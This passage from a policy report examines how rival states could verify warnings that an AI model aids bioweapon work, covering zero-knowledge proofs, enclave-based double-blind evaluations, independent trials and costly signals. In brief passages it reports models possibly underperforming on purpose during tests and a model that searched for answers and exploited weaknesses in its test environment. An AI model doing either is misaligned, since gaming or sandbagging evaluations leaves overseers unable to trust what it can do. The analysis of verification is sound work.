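Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a method designed never to record the secret, first at a conference in 2012 and then in *Nature*, in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). The method adapts the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, a procedure that convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

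An example with marbles shows how this can work. Alice has two bags of 37 marbles each and wants to prove to Bob that the numbers are equal without revealing them. She first prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and pours that many marbles into both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs, counts the marbles and finds that every pair matches, so the tenth pair probably matches too. Alice then empties one bag into each of the last two buckets. If Bob counts 5,255 marbles in both, he knows that the bags were equal, but he can't tell how many of the marbles came from them.

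If the bags really held 37 and 30 marbles, Alice could rig one pair by putting seven extra marbles in the second bucket. Her trick would work only if Bob left that pair until last, a one-in-ten chance.

The warhead version replaces marbles with neutrons:

1. The inspector obtains a reference warhead that she believes is genuine, for example by choosing one from a missile in service.
2. The owner privately loads two sets of neutron detectors with a "negative" of the reference warhead. Detectors that will sit behind the densest parts start with the highest counts, because few neutrons will reach them.
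3. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the object she is testing.
4. The owner fires neutrons through both objects. The neutrons that get through add to the counts already in the detectors.
5. The inspector reads the totals. If both objects match the negative, every detector shows about the same number, which is what it would have shown with no object in the way.

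The inspector learns nothing about the design from a uniform picture. To pass off a fake, the owner would need a negative of the fake and would have to hope that the inspector paired it with the fake rather than the real warhead. This would work half the time in one round, but only one time in 32 over five rounds. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50% after the first round and 95% after the fifth.

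In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tried this with metal cubes instead of warheads, placed under an aluminium hood. Their detectors contained a liquid in which neutrons form visible bubbles, so there were no electronics to hack. A matching arrangement of steel and aluminium cubes produced about 1,190 bubbles in each detector. The team made four fakes by rearranging the cubes. Three were obvious, but the fourth, which had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one, was borderline and needed more testing.

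Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, describe a more basic limit in their review, *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. The method shows only that objects are alike. Without a genuine reference warhead, every object could match and still be equivalent to "an empty container". A failed test can also leak secrets, because part of the negative then shows in the detectors. If the neutron source never came on, the inspector would see the whole negative.

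### From warheads to success counts

A trial record is digital, so a program can check it. The reporting state would first publish a cryptographic commitment, a digital fingerprint of the record that would expose any later change. The two states would then agree on a program that analyses the record and releases only the answer to one agreed question. They could run the program on a sealed computer that neither can look inside. Or the reporting state could run it alone and attach a zero-knowledge proof, a file showing that the agreed program produced the answer from the committed record, without revealing the record itself.

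Suppose 40 people had the model and 40 did not, and the states agreed to halt if at least ten more people succeeded with the model than without it. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. In the secret record, 18 people succeeded with the model and six without. The program calculates the difference, 12, and releases the word "yes". Each count could be anything from 0 to 40, so there are 1,681 possible pairs, 496 of which would produce a "yes". If the program released the risk ratio of 3 instead, only 13 pairs would fit.

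One answer reveals little, but a rival that could keep asking new questions would soon learn much more.

| Yes-or-no questions allowed | What the rival could work out |
|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the gap is at least ten |
| 7 | The exact gap |
| 11 | Both success counts |
| 80 | Which participants succeeded |

None of this would help an attacker much if the participants did a harmless task. The danger is greater if the program can also search the transcripts. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one item from a list of a million, so a rival could use them to identify a particular sequence or technique. The states should therefore fix the questions before the trial and limit the program to the outcomes. But a program that never reads the participants' work can't check whether the graders marked it correctly.

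Researchers have already built systems that analyse hidden data in this way. *STAR* (Servan-Schreiber, Kraska and colleagues, 2019) encrypts a dataset so that researchers can run statistical tests on it without seeing it. Several institutions each hold part of the key and must cooperate to decrypt a result. A public log records every test, so nobody can run 20 tests and report only the best one. The system could limit its output to whether a hypothesis passes or fails. One suggested use is for American and Chinese drug regulators to test their findings on each other's data.

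The system assumes that the owner of the data isn't working with the researchers who make the claim. That is reasonable when two regulators are checking each other. But in a halt dispute, the reporting state would both own the data and make the claim.

In *CoSMeTIC*, Shahid, Ramanan and colleagues (2026) use zero-knowledge proofs for clinical research. They compared simulated genetic data for 12 healthy people and 12 people with Huntington's disease, and proved, without revealing anyone's data, that they had done the statistical test correctly. The main preparation took about 48 minutes on a 16-processor virtual machine. An uplift trial may have several times as many people, but counting successes is a simpler calculation, so computing power probably wouldn't be the obstacle.

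The system can also give each participant a receipt proving that the analysis included their data, or show that it left someone out. In an uplift trial, receipts could expose a state that had dropped participants with inconvenient results. But the participants would have to be free to tell the rival, which is unlikely in a secret government trial.

### Correct sums on invented data

All these methods share the central weakness of a commitment, which is that they can't prove that real people did the tasks under the stated conditions. They can prove only that the program did the sum correctly on the data it received. In the example above, the reporting state could invent all 80 participants, with 18 successes in one group and six in the other. The sealed computer would still release a "yes", and the proof would be valid.

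*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes the same gap in business software. One AI agent can prove to another that a customer's order is below a spending limit without revealing the amount. The proof takes about six milliseconds to produce, but it covers only the number the first agent committed to, which may not match the company's records. In medical research, *Data Validation and Verification Using Blockchain in a Clinical Trial* describes a tamper-proof store for data from a breast cancer trial, but warns that someone could alter the data or impersonate a patient before the data reached the store.

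Warhead inspectors call their version of this problem the initialization problem. They can partly solve it by taking the reference warhead from a missile in service, since a state is unlikely to rely on fakes for its own defence. A trial record has no equally good reference. The closest substitute might be a reference trial, in which both states test the same openly downloadable model and compare their results. If the results agreed, the rival would know that the other laboratory could run a sound trial, but not whether it had run one on the model in dispute.

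A sealed analysis therefore raises the rival's confidence less than its mathematical certainty suggests. In the earlier example, the rival was 73% sure of the danger after allowing for errors and lies. If sealed analysis stopped half of the lies, the rival would be about 80% sure. But a state that could no longer falsify the analysis could falsify the data instead, and a rival that expected this would gain very little confidence.

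### Checking what happens in the laboratory

The rival could narrow this gap by collecting evidence during the trial. For example, a machine that measures the amount of virus in a tube could digitally sign each result, and the analysis program could reject unsigned results. Gopalakrishna built similar software that ties each proof to evidence of which program read the original value, but so far he has tested it only with a mock authority. Signed readings would force a state to make real samples instead of typing in successes, but a government laboratory could easily produce ten extra tubes of a harmless virus.

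Sealed cameras would help show who made the samples. Nuclear inspectors already use them to watch stores of nuclear material while the inspectors are away. In an uplift trial, cameras in tamper-evident cases could film the benches but not the computer screens, and sign and encrypt the footage. The recordings would stay in the building until the rival picked a few sessions at random for an agreed observer to watch. If trained staff secretly did the participants' work in eight of 39 sessions, five randomly chosen recordings would include at least one of those eight about 70% of the time.

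The rival should choose the sessions only after the trial has ended. If observers attended in person, the staff could behave well on just those days. Marleau and colleagues consider this late choice one of the most valuable parts of the warhead method, and it works with almost any type of measurement.

Random assignment can make cheating harder in a similar way. Without it, a state could create a gap of ten by planting ten trained biologists among the people with the model. If both states contributed to the random numbers that formed the groups, about half of the biologists would end up in the comparison group. The state could still cheat by having those biologists fail on purpose, but it would need about 20 accomplices instead of ten, and any of them might later talk.

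Observers allowed to watch but not copy anything could notice problems a camera would miss, such as a supposed beginner who handles equipment like a professional. Britain and Norway found that a country can let foreign inspectors into sensitive sites without giving away its secrets. But in their 2010 exercise at a British nuclear weapons establishment, the hosts withheld the building plans and wouldn't explain how the warhead containers were made. The Norwegian team left unsure how the activities they had discussed fitted into the dismantling process. The two governments concluded that both sides should agree detailed procedures long before a visit.

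Observers can remember what they see even if notes and cameras are banned. Marleau and colleagues report that weapons inspectors generally consider showing someone secret data equivalent to handing it over. The observers should therefore watch people working at the bench and stay away from the screens, where the model's advice would appear. All of these measures have to be in place before the trial starts, so they can't help verify a result that a state announces after running a trial on its own.

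### Testing the model without people

Testing the model without human participants avoids the problem of invented participants. A rival could write its own questions and put them to the reporting state's model inside a sealed computer, which would hide the questions from the developer and the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) from the rival. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that would release only the final result to both sides. Keeping the questions secret also makes it harder for a developer to train the model to do badly on them.

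*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, November 2026) reported the first test of this kind on a company's private model. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from 2025. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, supplied unpublished questions from a safety benchmark, including some on chemical and biological hazards. The team ran a second test with Singapore's AI safety institute. In a 2024 pilot with the UK institute and Anthropic, the software's developers had run only five questions, on the long-outdated model GPT-2.

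Both tests used a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the company operating the computer can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip, which the chip uses to sign a hash of the software it is running. Each side can check this signature before sending anything. The developer then sends the encrypted model, the evaluator sends the encrypted questions, and the enclave runs only code that both sides have approved. If one side wants to hide part of its code, the system can check that the hidden part uses only approved operations that can't send data out.

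The Google test fell short of this design. Google could not remove all of its proprietary code in time, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. The model ran on a single Nvidia chip, whereas the largest models need many. These compromises were acceptable between an American company and a cooperating evaluator, but a Chinese official would be asked to trust Google as both developer and cloud provider, as well as American chipmakers.

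*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on the cable between a data centre and the outside world that would record the traffic for later checks. The design aims to avoid relying on chips that both sides trust, but it is still only a schematic.

Rival states would also need to grade the test differently. AVERI's staff decrypted and read the model's answers, but an answer to a dangerous biological question could be as harmful as a transcript from a trial. The two states would have to use multiple-choice questions or an agreed grading program inside the enclave, and release only a total score.

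Such a test would be more convincing evidence that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. A weak model can't answer hard questions that its developer has never seen, so the reporting state would struggle to fake a high score unless it substituted a stronger model. A low score is easier to fake, because the state could train the model to perform badly on biology in general or make little effort to elicit its abilities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that it may be impossible to prove that a sufficiently advanced model isn't deliberately underperforming.

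A benchmark score, even an honest and high one, doesn't measure how much the model would help a beginner in a laboratory. A rule that halts training based on model scores would be much easier to verify than one based on a human trial. But it could stop training because of knowledge that beginners can't yet use, and it would miss any help the model gives with obstacles that come up only in laboratory work.

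### How long the tools would take to build

Two surveys have examined ways to verify AI agreements, and neither considers the sealed computer ready for use between hostile states. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that secure testing is nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations. It estimates that developing a reliable way to show that the tested model is the one the developer trained or deployed would take one to four years. But it warns that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-funded government, and Nvidia didn't design its chips' security features to resist advanced physical attacks. If existing chips have unfixable flaws, states may have to wait several more years for new chips.

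Baker and colleagues treat confidentiality as a basic requirement, since states won't accept checks that let others steal their models, data or code. Their survey covers a rule similar to a halt trigger, under which developers would have to test how much a new model increases access to weapons of mass destruction and deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing it widely. They describe six largely separate ways of checking compliance, three of which depend on technology, namely security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Baker and colleagues expect a state could get around all three until researchers make substantial progress. The other three depend on people, and they consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews the closest to ready.

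The warhead research suggests that progress may not be quick. According to *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, decades of work have still not produced a fully formulated protocol that both authenticates a warhead and keeps its design secret. AI tests are easier to practise because researchers can use ordinary computers and harmless questions, and researchers went from GPT-2 to a private Google model in two years. If states needed an answer before the hardware was ready, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests sending inspectors to watch the developer's staff run the tests. The inspectors would need enough access to confirm they were watching the right model, but greater access would also increase what they could leak.

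## Can a rival state find out for itself?

Published summaries, outside reviewers and sealed computers all require the reporting state's cooperation. Without that cooperation, a rival can still run its own trial, spy on the reporting state, and watch what that state does after its announcement.

### Running its own trial

Active Site's published design gives a rival state most of what it needs to run a similar trial with harmless stand-in tasks. The rival would not need the other side's transcripts.

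A rival's own trial would need a lot of people, however. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot in which people with no laboratory experience attempted a common research procedure, some with ChatGPT o1 and the internet and others with the internet alone. The pilot was too small to give a statistically significant result. To get a clear answer, a rival would probably need several months and more people than the 153 in Active Site's trial.

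Ideally, the rival would test the same model as the reporting state. Chinese researchers already test American models once companies release them. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory assessed 18 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that it accessed through the companies' online services, according to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). But a public version usually has safeguards, and a halt might concern a model that no outsider can use. If beginners did much better with the model's help despite the safeguards, that would support the warning, but the rival would learn little from a smaller improvement or none.

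The rival could instead use a Chinese model or one that anyone can download. It could then remove the safeguards and keep the same version throughout the trial, without a foreign company changing it halfway through.

### When one model's result applies to another

If a weaker model helps beginners, a stronger one probably does too, but the stronger one might help even if the weaker one doesn't. This seriously limits what China can learn from testing its own models, which are about seven months behind American ones by the estimate used earlier.

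In the earlier example, after allowing for errors and lies in the announcement, the rival was 73% sure the danger was real. Suppose it runs a trial that detects real uplift 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. If the rival's own model is weaker, suppose it has a 50% chance of giving dangerous uplift when the announced model does, and no chance when the announced model doesn't.

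| Result of the rival's trial | Belief in the danger if its model is equally capable | Belief in the danger if its model is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift | 98% | 96% |
| No uplift | 36% | 62% |

A positive result from the weaker model is almost as convincing to the rival as one from an equal model, but a negative result leaves the rival more worried than reassured.

These figures depend on the assumption that the more generally capable model is also better at biology, which may be wrong. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* reports that the nonprofit gave developers lists of dangerous biological topics to filter out of training data. An American model trained on filtered data could be worse at dangerous biology than a less capable Chinese model trained on everything. Filtering could also make stand-in tasks misleading, because a model might lack knowledge of pathogens and still give excellent advice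 on growing ordinary cells.

Two trials of the same model could also give different results if only one used external guardrails. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the Chinese model broke safety rules much more often without such guardrails than through a service that had them. The guardrails improved its resistance to deliberate attacks by 18.2 to 47.3 points out of 100, with the largest gain in biology.

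Elicitation is harder to match because it depends on what people do with the models. Zhang and colleagues let participants use several models and check one against another, so their result can't be attributed to any single model. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through the study, and only 11% of participants used it. A rival that gave its beginners one model and little training might find less uplift because the beginners used it less well.

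The two states could give both models the same harmless biology questions. Similar scores would make it more reasonable to apply one model's trial result to the other, but they wouldn't show that beginners could use both models equally well.

A rival seven months behind could also wait until its own model caught up and then test that. But catching up would require the training that the warning asked it to stop. If the warning was true, the rival would confirm it by building a second dangerous model, and if its developer released that model for download, as Chinese developers usually do, terrorists could get it too.

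### What Chinese laboratories have found

Chinese researchers have published benchmarks and tests of safeguards, but no Chinese institution appears to have published a biological uplift trial with human participants. In August, CISS's *AI × Bio* (2026), a podcast page from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, still raised the question of how to measure the real uplift that AI gives users.

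The Shanghai laboratory's 2025 assessment left open whether most models had crossed its yellow line, and rated their ability to troubleshoot laboratory protocols as less worrying than their knowledge of hazardous biology. Under the laboratory's framework, if a model crossed the red line, its developers would have to suspend development, deployment or both until they had reduced the risk. A leading Chinese laboratory has already accepted the principle behind a halt trigger, although the framework doesn't bind the government.

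The laboratory's next update, by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), covered five types of risk but did not retest biology. In July it published *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026), which found weaknesses in the biological safeguards of both American and Chinese models but simulated novice users instead of recruiting them. The same month, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Peking University also warned that AI agents could reduce the knowledge needed for dangerous work, according to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI Language Models Enable Biosecurity Risks by Lowering DNA Synthesis Barriers* (2026).

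Concordia AI published the most recent Chinese evidence in November. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, but the fee was agreed in advance and DeepSeek had no power to change the findings. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat the human scores used for comparison on some biological benchmarks. Concordia AI concluded that the model might reduce the knowledge people need for some tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, including solving problems in the laboratory. The model's dangerous capabilities were still below those of the best closed and downloadable models in all five areas tested.

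American and British researchers have reported similar or stronger results on tests without human participants. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AISI found that models outperform experts with doctorates at writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on three biological tasks, including writing code for laboratory robots. Every agent beat the median expert on all three, though the agents were weaker where a task needed new reasoning instead of published knowledge. In three laboratory checks, a robot running scripts from OpenAI's o4-mini-high assembled DNA.

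The two sides also agree that safeguards are imperfect. Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, noted in 2025 that the Shanghai laboratory's findings resembled those of Western laboratories. But the agreement is about models' knowledge and whether they refuse requests. There is no published Chinese result to compare with Active Site's on whether models help beginners do laboratory work.

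Chinese testers have also had other priorities. *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, that found foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. Those priorities may be changing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged risks from combining AI with biology. The same month, in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University listed biological risks among those China and the US share.

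### What agreement between rivals is worth

A Chinese trial that confirmed an American warning would be strong evidence because it would go against China's competitive interest by supporting a halt that left China behind. An American lie could not affect the result of a Chinese trial, so the rival's belief could rise from 73% to 98% after a positive result on an equally capable model.

That figure assumes that errors in the two trials are independent. Suppose instead that every honest false alarm comes from a flaw in the stand-in task, and that the rival copies the task. The rival would detect the lies by running its own trial, but it would also repeat every honest false alarm, so it would be only 86% sure after two positive results.

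Copying is a real possibility, because testers in both countries already use some of the same tools. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that the framework from the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI prescribes the benchmarks WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench for biological risk. Western researchers use both, and Zhang and colleagues included LAB-Bench in their study. The Shanghai laboratory also ran some of its general tests with Inspect, software from the British institute. Shared tools make scores easier to compare, but a fault in a shared benchmark would affect both countries' results.

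Some shared faults would make a model seem more dangerous than it is, for example if a benchmark's answers are online. Concordia AI checked for this, and also found that DeepSeek's model sometimes searched for answers directly or exploited weaknesses in the test environment.

Other faults would hide the danger. Brent and McKelvey warn that poor benchmarks and overestimating the need for hands-on experience can create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. If American and Chinese testers both assumed that beginners needed an expert beside them, they might set the wrong tasks and agree that a dangerous model was safe.

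The rival should repeat one of the reporting state's tasks and add others that its own scientists design. If its results matched the reported ones on the shared task but differed from them on the new tasks, the choice of task would probably explain the difference.

### The costs of repeating a trial

Each new trial teaches more people laboratory skills. Active Site offered each participant up to 156 hours in the laboratory, or almost 24,000 hours in total if everyone attended every session. Far more people learn the same techniques at university, so this is a weak objection to a trial that uses stand-in tasks, though it would be a strong one if the tasks were dangerous.

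A second trial also creates a second set of transcripts, held in a country with different security. If each set had a 3% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaked would be about 6%.

The greatest drawback of a rival running its own trial may be the suspicion it causes. In NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, the biosecurity specialist Nathan Paxton points out that using a biological tool reveals almost nothing about the user's intentions. He draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who showed that leaders tend to assume the worst of each other and that suspicion in one area spreads to others. Given the history of secret biodefence projects, American officials who learned of a closed Chinese trial might think they had found a weapons programme, and Chinese officials might think the same of an American trial. The rival could reduce this risk by announcing the trial beforehand and publishing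 its harmless tasks.

A joint trial would avoid the duplication. The two states could use one laboratory, one group of beginners and one set of records, with staff from both countries watching.

### Warnings that cost the sender something

The reporting state can also make its announcement more believable by giving something up. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon described two ways to do this. A state sinks costs when it gives up something at the start that it can't recover, for example by spending money to mobilise troops. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it breaks its word, as a leader does by making a public promise that voters would punish them for abandoning. Leaders in Fearon's model never bluff with either signal. On average they do better by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

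A government that halted its own training before asking anyone else to stop would be sinking costs, because its developers would lose time they could not get back. Withdrawing a profitable model would also sink costs, through lost sales. To tie its hands, the government could pass a law banning further training until an international panel approved it. Breaking that law would be politically embarrassing and might lead to a court case.

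This works because an honest state should be willing to give up more than a lying one. Suppose that persuading the rival to halt is worth 100 units to a state that has found real danger, because it reduces the risk of an epidemic, but only 40 to a state that invented the danger to slow a competitor. If a state must give up 60 units to halt first, and doing so persuades the rival, the honest state gains 40 and the liar loses 20, so only the honest state would do it. If a state must give up only 30, both would do it and the rival would learn nothing.

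The rival therefore has to estimate how much the state gives up by making the gesture. In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to join it. The Reagan administration refused, arguing among other things that the Soviet Union had just completed a busy series of tests and would lose little by stopping. A pause in AI training would be equally unconvincing if the developer had just finished its newest model. The state might also keep training in secret. A rival could more easily confirm the withdrawal of a popular model, because customers would almost certainly notice.

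A state can destroy its weapons and still fail to convince its rivals that it has given them up. In 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States then destroyed its stockpile. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972 but secretly expanded its own programme. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in that programme who later defected, recalled that he and his colleagues had thought the American renunciation was a cover for continued work.

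A sacrifice also shows only that the government believes its own warning. A state misled by a faulty trial would be just as willing to halt as one with a good trial, so even a perfect signal couldn't raise the rival's confidence above 89%, the limit given earlier for a remedy that only prevents lying.

Costly signals do much less to support a claim that a model is safe. A state that makes this claim usually wants to keep training and selling, which is profitable whether or not the claim is true, so it isn't giving up anything that a liar would want to keep. It could promise to pay a large penalty if a later trial found dangerous uplift, and a state that knew its model was dangerous would be more reluctant to promise this. But the penalty would deter lying only if somebody was likely to discover the danger, and the state could make that less likely by restricting access to the model.

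### What spies can confirm

Intelligence services may be able to find out whether a government privately believes what it has announced. On 24 July 1945, at the Potsdam conference, President Harry Truman told Joseph Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin showed little surprise. Soviet spies had been reporting on the atomic bomb project for years. He therefore had good reason to believe Truman but could not reveal why.

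A rival checking an uplift trial could look for similar confirmation. Officials who had found a danger would probably discuss it in private messages and might order more vaccines. The rival could also look for signs that the laboratory had recruited and paid dozens of beginners. None of this evidence contains a method for making a virus, so it would be safer to collect than the transcripts. Stealing the model would let the rival run its own trial on the same system, but it would also give the rival any dangerous capability the model has, and the theft could wreck any agreement.

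Spying is less reliable for biology than for missiles or large data centres. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that biological capability is harder to observe and measure than cyber capability. A reporting state that expected spying could also plant false messages. The rival should therefore give more weight to evidence that would be expensive to fake, such as months of wages paid to real participants, than to a single stolen memo.

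The rival can act on what its spies find without showing anyone the evidence. But if it uses the evidence to persuade others, it again faces the dilemma that Carnegie and Carson describe, because disclosing the evidence can reveal how the rival got it. In April 1986, President Ronald Reagan publicly described intercepted Libyan messages to justify air strikes on Libya, and Libya reportedly changed its codes afterwards.

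This is a bigger problem when the spies find that the warning is false. A rival that privately confirmed a real danger could simply halt. If it learned from a spy that the trial was a fake, it would want to keep training, and other countries would see it as apparently breaking the agreement for no reason. It could instead use the tip to choose participants for an independent reviewer to interview, and hide their names among others chosen at random. The reviewer could then expose the lie without learning about the spy.
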